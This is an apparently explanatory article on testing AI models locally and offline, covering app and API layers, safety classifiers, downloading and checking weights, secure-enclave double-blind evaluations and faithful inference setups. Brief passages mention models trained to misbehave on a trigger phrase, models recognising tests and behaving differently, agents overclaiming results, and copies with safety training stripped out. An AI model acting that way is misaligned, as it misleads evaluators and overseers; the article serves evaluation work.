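# Testing AI systems locally and offline

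## What local and offline testing is, and the case for it

Local and offline testing are two ways of examining an AI model apart from the online service through which most people use it. In a local test, the model runs on machines the tester controls. In an offline test, neither the model nor any tool it uses can reach the internet. Testers often combine the two, but can do either alone. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. To run such a model, a tester needs its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, subject to its licence. Many of the best-known commercial models are not open-weight, so outsiders cannot run them on their own machines.

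### One question, three routes

Suppose a tester wants to know how a model answers a question about mixing two common medicines. If the developer offers the model in every form, the tester can type the question into a chat app, send it from a program through an API (an interface to a model on the provider's servers), or load the weights on their own machine and ask there. The question is the same each time, and the weights may be too, but the material around them differs a good deal.

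The app adds the most to the model's input. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for its Claude models start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions and background facts. Anthropic publishes only one of the versions for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Apps can also add stored user data. ChatGPT keeps a memory bank for each user, and Google's Gemini draws on search history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) found that a model can answer the same question differently depending on which user's account is used.

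Filters can also affect test results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers, which automatically check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with anything else the model reads, including memory, files and search results. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, such as one for penetration testing, the app by default reruns it on a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and labels the reply with that model's name, so a tester who overlooked the label would score the wrong model.

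The app's system prompt does not apply on the API, where the tester writes the instructions. If the classifiers stop a request, the API returns a stop reason unless the customer has set up a fallback. The API still uses the classifiers, however, and it runs on the provider's servers, which the tester cannot inspect. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from prompt to answer into nine layers and describes each for the app and the API. A local run has the same nine layers, and the tester controls them.

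| Layer | Chat app | API | Tester's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text box, which may preprocess the text | The developer's formatted request | Whatever the tester feeds in |
| Account and routing | Subscription tier, feature flags, trial groups | Account and requested model name; hidden routing possible | None |
| User context | Custom instructions, past conversation, memory | Only the messages sent | Only what the tester supplies |
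| Provider's instructions | Hidden system prompt | Usually none | None |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The provider's defaults | Some open to the developer | All open to the tester |
| Scheduling, batching, caching | Out of sight | Out of sight, perhaps under other policies | The tester's own software |
| Weights | A version the provider selects | A named version, which outsiders cannot verify | A file in the tester's hands |
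| Tools | May start automatically | Only on request | Only those the tester connects |
| Output processing | Formatting, citations, possible filters | Raw response; earlier filtering possible | Raw output |

The serving stack usually means everything between the weights and the user: the inference software (the program that loads the weights and computes answers), system prompt, filters, routing and stored user data. Wang, Baumann and colleagues use the term only for the scheduling layer. These layers can affect scores. In that group's audit, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app on average, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o pointed users towards help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follows a reporting checklist that includes how researchers accessed the model, since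 this may change the responses.

There is also a fourth route, which people easily mistake for local testing: an open-weight model on somebody else's servers. Dozens of companies host such models and sell access. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that the buyer gets a "service object", which they write as

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t).$$

Here $v$ is the model version, $p$ the provider, $\pi$ the protocol for requests, $W$ the length of text the service will accept, $C$ the price, $L$ the spread of speeds, $R$ the reliability and $t$ the time of measurement. Only $v$ belongs to the model. Everything else can vary while the model's name stays the same, and providers may also add safety wrappers or compress the weights. The authors work for a firm whose service compares such providers, so they have some stake in the differences being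 large. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, missed 61% of one set of checks when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. Each host had ten runs per scenario, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, such a result describes a model and a host together, and a reader who sees "open-weight" in a methods section should not assume that the testers downloaded the model.

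### Four constraints that people run together

A laptop with its Wi-Fi off combines four test conditions, and each can change without the others.

One feature of a local test is that the tester controls the machine, which means installing the software, reading the logs and deciding when anything changes. The tester doesn't have to own the machine. Someone who rents a server, copies the weights onto it and administers it is running a local test, even if the server is in another country and has a fast internet connection. Secure enclaves are harder to classify because neither party has full control. An enclave is protected hardware that can run a test on a model without the owner of either seeing the other's material.

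Offline means that the model and its tools cannot reach the internet. Air-gapped is stricter and means that they have no network connection to any outside system. A workstation that can reach a hospital's other computers but not the internet is offline but not air-gapped.

Resources come next, namely memory, numerical precision, time and electrical power. A model with 7 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes of memory to store them at 32 bits (four bytes) each, 14 at 16 bits, a common precision for released models, and 3.5 at 4 bits. Storing the weights with fewer bits each is called quantisation, and it lets a large model fit on a small device, though it may reduce quality. These resource limits are independent of the network connection. A tester can limit the memory on a cloud server, or run a model at full precision on expensive hardware that is offline.

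The last is depth of access. A tester with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also read and change the weights and the internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Running a model locally and offline doesn't guarantee white-box access. A phone's built-in assistant may run entirely on the device and work in flight mode, but if the manufacturer has locked the weights away, the phone's owner has only black-box access.

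Mixed cases are common in research. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Its harness (the software that gives a model tasks and tools, then records and scores what it does) ran the agents' tools in isolated containers that could reach only a short list of network addresses. The models themselves ran on commercial servers, so the test as a whole was neither local nor offline, even though the tools had almost no internet access.

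Keeping the four apart matters most when a test goes badly. If a model does well in the cloud but poorly on a disconnected phone, the cause might be quantisation, the missing web search, or a time limit that cut the answer short. A tester who changed all of these at once cannot tell which one was responsible and has to vary them one at a time.

### The other meaning of "offline evaluation"

Many papers call an evaluation "offline" if it runs on prepared material away from real users, whether or not it uses a network. This usage comes from the testing of websites and recommendation systems. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, defines offline evaluation by its static, ready-made datasets. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) counts unit tests and "golden sets" of approved examples as offline, and the monitoring of a live product as online. Wang, Ho and Koyejo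 use the term for independent questions to a model with no memory of earlier ones. They say these may go "through API calls or directly on a device", and they used OpenAI's and Google's servers for their own offline runs.

Even writers who share this usage apply it differently. The survey classes reactive simulations as online assessment, whereas *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) has a category of "offline user simulations", in which a program plays the user and responds to what the model wrote.

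A test can be offline in one sense and online in the other. Sending a fixed list of exam questions to a cloud API is offline testing by the survey's definition, but it requires an internet connection throughout. An agent that spends six hours clicking through imitation websites in an air-gapped laboratory is undergoing an online assessment by the same definition, even though it has no internet access. From here on, "offline" refers only to the network.

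### The case for testing this way

*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed analysis of models that companies offer only through a web page or an API, groups the difficulties of studying them under access, reproducibility, reliability and trust. Three of these bear directly on the case for local testing, which helps least consistently with access. The services charge by the token, and because of the way they split text into tokens, some languages cost up to fifteen times as much as English. Their licences also prevent outsiders from copying the model or fully studying it. A downloaded model has no per-token charge, but running it requires suitable hardware. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of reproducibility, tried 17 models for reading 58,600 papers, dropped the three open-weight ones for lack of processors,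 and ended up relying on a closed Google model. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders cannot run it locally at any price. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam and ran all of them through one online gateway. The closed models could not be run locally, and running only the open ones locally would have left the providers' default settings on just one side of the comparison.

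For a tester who has the weights and the machines to run them, the simplest argument for local testing is that the model doesn't change. OpenAI released Codex, a code-writing model, in August 2021, and nearly a hundred papers used it before the company announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model. Blankvoort (2026), an advocate of open models, treats all of those papers as no longer reproducible in *The benefits of open-source AI*. Providers also alter models that remain on sale, and La Malfa and colleagues explain why a customer can hardly prove it. A customer could store some answers and compare them with later ones, but the services have given varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next token. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used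 only open-weight models for this reason. However, fixed weights keep only one of the nine layers constant. *ODAR* (2026), which describes a system for routing questions between a fast model and a slow one, supplies a software container and exact quantisation settings for its open-weight version, which suggests that the weights alone are not enough.

A local copy also comes without the provider's filters. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on its Fable 5 model in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. A biology test through the app would have given different results before and after, although Fable had not changed. Filters also interfere with elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. (Refusals learned in training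 remain in a local copy because they are part of the weights.) The filtered system needs testing too, because it is what the public uses. Neumann and Singh fault existing audits in *Caught in the Cascade* for missing the "middle layers" between user and model, and in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) they ask for audits of whole systems to complement those of models. They seem right to want both, since an unfiltered test shows what a model can do if somebody gets round the filter. Vetted testers may not need a local copy for that, however. Anthropic gives some verified organisations access to Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 list a model, Mythos 5.2, that only verified organisations can use. The provider still decides who qualifies and for which models, and Opus 5.5 was not included in the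 cybersecurity programme when Anthropic described the programme.

Local testing also keeps test questions away from the model's provider. A provider that receives questions through a hosted service may train a later model on them, which La Malfa and colleagues call "user contamination". They surveyed terms of service and found that some companies let customers opt out of this and others did not. In March 2023, OpenAI made opting out the default for its API but not for its web app. A local tester does not have to rely on such policies. Disconnecting the model from the network also stops it from looking up test data posted online, which a model with a browser can find and unpack even when the data is compressed. Neither measure helps if the questions, or close variants of them, were already in the training data when the model was downloaded, and La Malfa and colleagues doubt that anyone can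 guarantee an uncontaminated test without the developer's cooperation.

Testing agents offline also protects people who have no part in the test. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can send email, publish software or probe a stranger's server, either because the task called for it or because the agent misread the task. If the agent is offline, its mistakes stay on the test machines. However, offline tests are less realistic. Agents in ordinary use spend much of their effort looking things up and downloading software, so an offline test may understate what they can do, whether helpful or harmful. A model may also infer from a strangely empty network that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as test recognition. How much realism is lost depends on how well the tester can replace the missing internet.

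The fifth argument rests on white-box access, which lets a tester with the weights inspect the model's computation, or alter it and see what changes. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a hosted model's explanation of its answer is only more output in response to another prompt, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the first answer. *ODAR* mentions a smaller benefit, the full list of probabilities for each next token, which APIs cut off after the top few. None of this strictly requires a download, because a provider could return internal states and probabilities along with each answer. La Malfa and colleagues recommend that providers do so as a compromise with commercial secrecy. But Anthropic restricts access even to the reasoning its models write out in words, using a classifier on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that blocks requests to repeat it verbatim.

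Finally, some systems are offline when people use them, such as an assistant on a phone without signal, or a model in a factory that keeps its machines off the internet. For these systems, a local, offline test is the realistic one, provided that the tester uses the same device and the same quantised weights. A test through an API would include servers, search tools and filters that the system will never have. But an offline test reveals little about what people encounter when they use ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the figure that Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite.

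## Getting a model to test

What a tester can learn about a model depends a lot on the access its developer gives outsiders. Some developers publish the weights. Others keep them private and either invite selected testers to work on the company's machines or sell access through an API. In 2026 Google tried another arrangement, placing its model and other organisations' secret questions together inside a secure enclave. These arrangements differ in who sees the questions, who can change the model and how much of it the tester can inspect.

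### Downloading the weights

Downloading a model gives the tester the most freedom. Nobody else sees the questions, the model stays the same until the tester changes it, and the tester can inspect every weight. The developer doesn't have to approve the test or even know about it.

In October 2026, the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were testing Chinese open-weight models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) relays a Politico report on the tests that cited three EU officials. A Commission spokesman, Maciej Berestecki, said the JRC had not negotiated special access or licences with the Chinese developers. The JRC ran the models on its own secure scientific infrastructure, in a study comparing their abilities, limitations and risks with those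 of leading American and European models. The Commission had no plans to use the Chinese models itself. ENISA's director said his agency was testing Chinese models too. Berestecki spoke only for the JRC, but ENISA probably did not need special access either, because anyone can download the weights.

Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, a later article on a Turkish technology site, says ENISA ran its tests on air-gapped networks but gives no source. LB.ua's account mentions only secure infrastructure, as does Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, and a secure server can still have network connections. The JRC's tests were local, but the public evidence doesn't establish that its tests or ENISA's were offline.

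Both bodies could have sent their questions to the Chinese companies' own services. Estonia's justice ministry has given reasons not to do that with anything sensitive. ERR News' *Estonia warns public to avoid DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico AI platforms* reports that the ministry told state agencies, businesses and families to stop using the hosted DeepSeek and Qwen chatbots. The ministry's objections to DeepSeek included data processing in China, the application of Chinese law, and risks of censorship and influence. Running the weights in Europe keeps the test questions out of China but doesn't remove censorship or bias that the model learned in training.

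The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, also hosted DeepSeek's models itself when it evaluated them in 2025. It downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so the questions did not pass through DeepSeek's service. These tests were local even though the machines were rented, and they provide less evidence about DeepSeek's own app.

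Chinese open models may become harder to get. According to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, China's commerce ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. An expert panel proposed tiered rules, under which basic open-source tools would only need to be registered, while developers would have to keep the most sensitive models unpublished or within China. China may not adopt the rules, and they may cover only future models. They could do little about existing copies. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the EU by the think tank CFG, points out that nobody can recall weights after their release.

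### Checking the licence and the file

Anyone can download open weights, but the licence determines how they may be used. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* describes open-weight models as free to run, subject to the licence. Some licences permit almost any use, while others exclude certain purposes, large companies or whole regions. Meta, for instance, does not license its Llama 4 models to companies with their main place of business in the EU. Some tests involve further training, so a tester also needs to know whether the licence allows them to modify the model and release the modified version.

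Testers usually check a downloaded model file with a hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. The tester computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the one the developer published. A match rules out a damaged download, but if the file and the hash came from the same web page, an intruder who replaced one could have replaced the other. The developer's digital signature, or a hash obtained through a separate channel, is better evidence of where the file came from. Recording the hashes with the results lets a later tester confirm that they have the same weights.

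Opening the file can also be risky, because Python's pickle format, which many older models use, can carry instructions that the computer executes while loading the weights. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. But some models come with their own code, which a careful tester reads before running.

A model's name may be a poor guide to its origin. When Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, its configuration files showed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who compared "Japanese" with "Chinese" models without checking those files could be comparing closely related models. Altered copies are a more serious problem for safety tests. CFG says thousands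 of variants with their safety training removed are in circulation. A tester who downloaded one by mistake and measured how often it refuses dangerous requests would blame the original developer for someone else's changes.

None of these checks can show that the developer's own file is harmless. A model may have learned in training to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and its hash would still match. Finding such behaviour requires testing the model, and some of these tests need access to its internal activity.

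### Asking for a closed model

Most of the strongest models are closed, so a tester has to ask the developer for access. Developers rarely share the weights, which cost a great deal to produce and could help attackers if they leaked. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators do get direct access to weights for some high-stakes work, such as reading a model's internal activity, but mostly when they work for the developer or have close ties to it.

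Testing on the developer's premises or servers can therefore allow more inspection than any API, but it makes the testers less independent. The developer administers the machines, so it can see the questions unless the two sides arrange otherwise, and it can replace the model between sessions. Testers can ask for a hash of the weights before and after testing, but they rely on the developer's computers to produce it. They can also negotiate a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions. Such a contract may be enough for a test that anyone can repeat later with new questions, but a secret benchmark meant to last for years could be spoiled if the developer accidentally kept the questions in a log file.

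When the developer offers only an API, the tester has black-box access and the provider can read every question. The provider can also change the model or its filters. Its terms of service apply to the test, and such terms commonly forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, which some safety tests involve. Without written permission, a tester may lose the account partway through, even if the method is sound.

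The wait for access to a closed model can vary widely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, in April, but the Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5.

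"A week against five months" overstates the contrast. The week runs from Astra's release, but the five months run from the announcement of the first Mythos, which Anthropic has never released to the general public. Counting from June, when Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access, the wait was a little over three months. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also given ENISA an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some of the arrangements for Astra may therefore have already been in place.

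Part of the delay came from bargaining over terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two sides were discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. A cybersecurity agency might want to use Mythos to test its own software, but would not want an American company to see every flaw the model found. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks also concerned secure access on the European side.

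In June the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and the related but more restricted Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* dates the end of those restrictions to 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained open only to approved American organisations for some time afterwards. The shutdown would have stopped any outside test then running through Anthropic's servers, while a test on downloaded weights could have continued.

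ENISA had to wait for access to the model, and the terms limit the agency to defensive work. A Commission spokesperson said ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed the configuration ENISA received. Readers of any results would therefore be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter Anthropic applied to this customer.

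The Commission has some leverage over future cases. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a spokesperson said the Commission would obtain Mythos "if needed" once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission has not said whether that pressure led to the agreement. It has also announced a secure platform, which ENISA and the JRC will build, for testing AI in cybersecurity, including in simulated environments. The target is the end of 2026, according to Techzine. The platform could settle the European side's security arrangements in advance, but a developer would still have to agree to put its model there.

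### Sealing the model and the questions together

A secure enclave is meant to allow testing without exposing either the questions or the weights. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

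Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the idea earlier, in 2024, when they used PySyft to test GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had anything secret to protect in that trial. Both sides did in the 2026 pilot, where AVERI's questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

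Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the participating organisations, describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for scoring the answers.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed record of its software and checks that record. This check is called remote attestation.
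4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model or questions to work with.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code only after both approvals, then releases the result to one side or both, as they have agreed.

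Remote attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. The enclave then signs the list of hashes. A remote evaluator can check the signature, compare the hashes with the expected ones, and refuse to send anything if they differ. The signed record must also include a fresh random number from the evaluator, so that nobody can pass off an old record as new.

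A matching hash shows only that the enclave is running one particular program. To know what that program does, someone must be able to read its source code, build it and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues call for such reproducible builds in every layer above the chip maker's closed firmware.

During the run, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a new key it creates each time the enclave starts, so an employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get unreadable data. The blacked-out code might still contain an instruction to send the questions elsewhere, so a checking tool confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, such as adding arrays of numbers, and none that can reach the network.

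At the end of the AVERI test, the institute's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. Google received neither the questions nor the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as mutual secrecy that both sides can verify cryptographically. Trask and colleagues are more cautious about how far the pilot achieved that.

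Gemini's software used proprietary components that Google judged too hard to replace for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation record.

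That last point weakens the guarantee more than it might seem to, because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In most uses the cloud provider is a third party, but in this pilot it was Google, the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. A neutral cloud provider would make the arrangement more convincing, as would attestation that did not pass through Google. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs open-weight models in protected hardware and uses attestation tools from Intel for the processor and from NVIDIA for the graphics chip.

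AVERI could not inspect the weights in the enclave, and the published steps include no check that they were the ones Google serves to customers as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google could help by publishing a hash of the weights in its commercial service and letting the enclave compare it with the hash of the sealed copy. There is no sign that Google switched models, but an evaluator whose results will support a public safety claim would want more evidence than the company's assurance.

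The pilot shows that two organisations can run a real commercial model on a real secret benchmark without handing either over. The technical report gives no scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is. The pilot did not include white-box work. An evaluator could in principle submit code that reads the model's internal activity, but the owner would have to approve that code and the release of its output, which might expose the secrets the enclave was meant to protect. The test ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many machines. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves of that size to future work. They put the loss of computing speed below 5%, citing NVIDIA's engineers, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

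### Which route for which question

A tester can use any route with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the choice depends on what the tester most needs to protect or inspect, and on what the developer will allow.

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an open-weight model gives the same answers a year later | Download | Keeping and checking the exact files |
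| How an open-weight model handles confidential documents | Download | Licence terms; flaws trained into the weights |
| How a closed model scores on questions its developer must not see | Secure enclave | The developer's consent; trust in the cloud provider and chip maker |
| What happens inside a closed model as it answers | Developer's premises or servers, with access to the weights | The developer chooses the testers and controls the machines |
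| How well a closed model finds security flaws with fewer filters | Vetted access on the provider's servers | Long negotiations; limits on use; undisclosed settings |
| How a commercial service treats ordinary customers | Chat app or API | The provider sees the questions and can change the model |
| How a closed model performs on a weak or disconnected machine | Developer's premises, or a device that comes with the model | Outsiders usually have no copy to run |

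## Running the model faithfully and repeatably

After downloading a model, a tester needs to run it as its developer intended. A wrongly formatted prompt is harder to notice than too little memory, which usually stops the program with an error message. With the wrong format, the model usually still writes fluent answers, but they may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### Memory and cost

To store its weights, a model needs

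$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8},$$

where "parameters" is another name for the weights. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits.

The largest open-weight models are more than ten times that size. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. The weights take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Much of the model consists of 128 sub-networks called "experts", and only a few of them process each token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports from the model's documentation that about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

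Every example in that documentation uses eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). Eight NVIDIA H200s with 140 GB of memory each have 1,120 GB in total, enough for 8-bit weights but not for 16-bit ones. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB, so the tester would have to reduce the weights to about 4 bits, which may change the model's behaviour.

The weights are not all that has to fit. For every token it has read or written, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This attention cache takes up

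$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times B \times T,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the size of each head, $B$ the bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes, and a text of 32,768 tokens needs 10.7 GB. If the tester runs 16 such texts at once, the cache needs 172 GB, more than the 16-bit weights. (Some models compress the cache or drop old tokens in certain layers, and for those the formula gives too high a figure.)

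Renting a machine costs the number of GPUs times the hours times the price per GPU-hour. At an assumed price of $3, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, or $576 if left running for a day. Small models are far cheaper to test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a feature of the inference program SGLang, reports about 1,250 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 handling 16 requests at once. At that speed, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each take about seven minutes and cost around 33 cents at $3 an hour. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, might use 30,000 tokens per answer, so the same 500 prompts would take more than three hours.

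### Faults that produce no error message

A language model will compute a next token for any sequence of tokens, sensible or not, so a badly prepared prompt doesn't crash anything. A common source of error is the chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Developers train each model on a particular template, and even closely related models can need different ones. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) print the templates they used. The one for Qwen2.5-7B starts with a system message that introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen model, has no system message and ends with a marker that opens a section for reasoning. If a tester used the Qwen template for both, the DeepSeek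 model might skip its reasoning and score badly for that reason alone.

A missing chat template matters especially in safety tests, because developers mostly use the chat format when they train models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that receives a request without the template may continue the text instead of refusing, and the tester would record a failure that ordinary users might never see.

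| Fault | How it happens | What the output looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing chat template | The software uses another model's markers, leaves them out, or adds the opening marker twice | The model continues the question, writes the user's next message or doesn't stop; in mild cases it just answers a little worse |
| Tokeniser mismatch | The tokeniser, which turns text into numbered tokens, comes from another model or version | Nonsense if most numbers are wrong; stray symbols, odd spacing or trouble with certain languages if only a few are |
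| Broken tool-call parsing | The harness doesn't recognise the format in which the model asks for a tool | The request appears as ordinary text, the log shows no tool use, and the agent repeats itself or invents a result |
| Truncated context | The software drops part of a long prompt or cuts the answer off at a length limit | The model overlooks early instructions or can't find a document in the prompt; answers break off before the conclusion |
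| Wrong sampling settings | The program applies its own defaults for temperature and similar settings | Odd word choices and rambling if the temperature is too high; repeated passages if it is too low |

Mild cases are easy to miss because most of the output looks normal. If the harness misparses one tool call in ten, the agent seems slightly less capable than it is. Length limits can also distort comparisons between models. Yuan and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens per answer and the other models 2,048. With the lower limit, a reasoning model could run out of tokens before finishing its answer, and the scoring program would mark it wrong. Counting the answers that end exactly at the limit is a quick way to find this fault.

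### Checking the local copy

A tester can look for formatting faults first and then for faults in the computation:

1. Format a few conversations with the developer's own template and tokeniser, including one with a system message, one with several turns and one with a tool call. Compare the resulting token numbers with those the local software feeds to the model. They should match exactly.
2. Reproduce a score that the developer has published, using the same prompts, sampling settings, length limits and scoring method. A large benchmark is better for this. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.
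3. Give the same text to the local software and to a reference implementation, usually the developer's own code, and compare the probabilities that the two compute for each next token.
4. Read some of the transcripts, especially the longest ones and any with tool calls.

Local results have to be compared with published scores for the same version of the model. Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview through its API on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, three weeks of extra training had raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores, so the preview's scores are the wrong reference for the downloaded weights. The prompt format has to match as well. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran their benchmarks without chat templates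 and warn that their scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do.

A matching score is reassuring, but two faults can cancel out, and a fault that affects only long prompts won't show in a benchmark of short ones. Token probabilities give a finer check. The text should be fixed in advance, since if each program wrote its own answer, one different word early on would make the rest impossible to compare. At each position the tester can calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

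$$D = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the reference program's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the local program's. The result is zero if all the probabilities agree, and it grows as they move apart.

Some difference is normal. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab ran a model with 8 billion parameters in two programs, one for training and one for generating text. The divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, and fell to zero when the company made the two programs calculate identically. This was one experiment with one model, so 0.001 is only a rough guide. The point at which a gap appears can help to locate a fault. A large gap from the first few tokens suggests the wrong weights or number format, while one that appears only after several thousand tokens suggests a problem with long contexts. But this comparison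 can't detect a wrong template if both programs receive the same wrongly formatted tokens, which is why the first step checks the tokens separately.

After these checks, the tester should record the setup in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild it. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run*, an essay on evaluation records, recommends saving the exact model version, software versions, prompts, sampling settings and scoring code. The saved prompts should include any text the harness adds. The essay also recommends keeping failed runs and counting retries. If a harness retries whenever an answer is in the wrong format, the final score measures the model and the retries together. A tester who reports only the successful attempts makes the model look more reliable than it was.

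### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Like the hosted services, a correctly installed local model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

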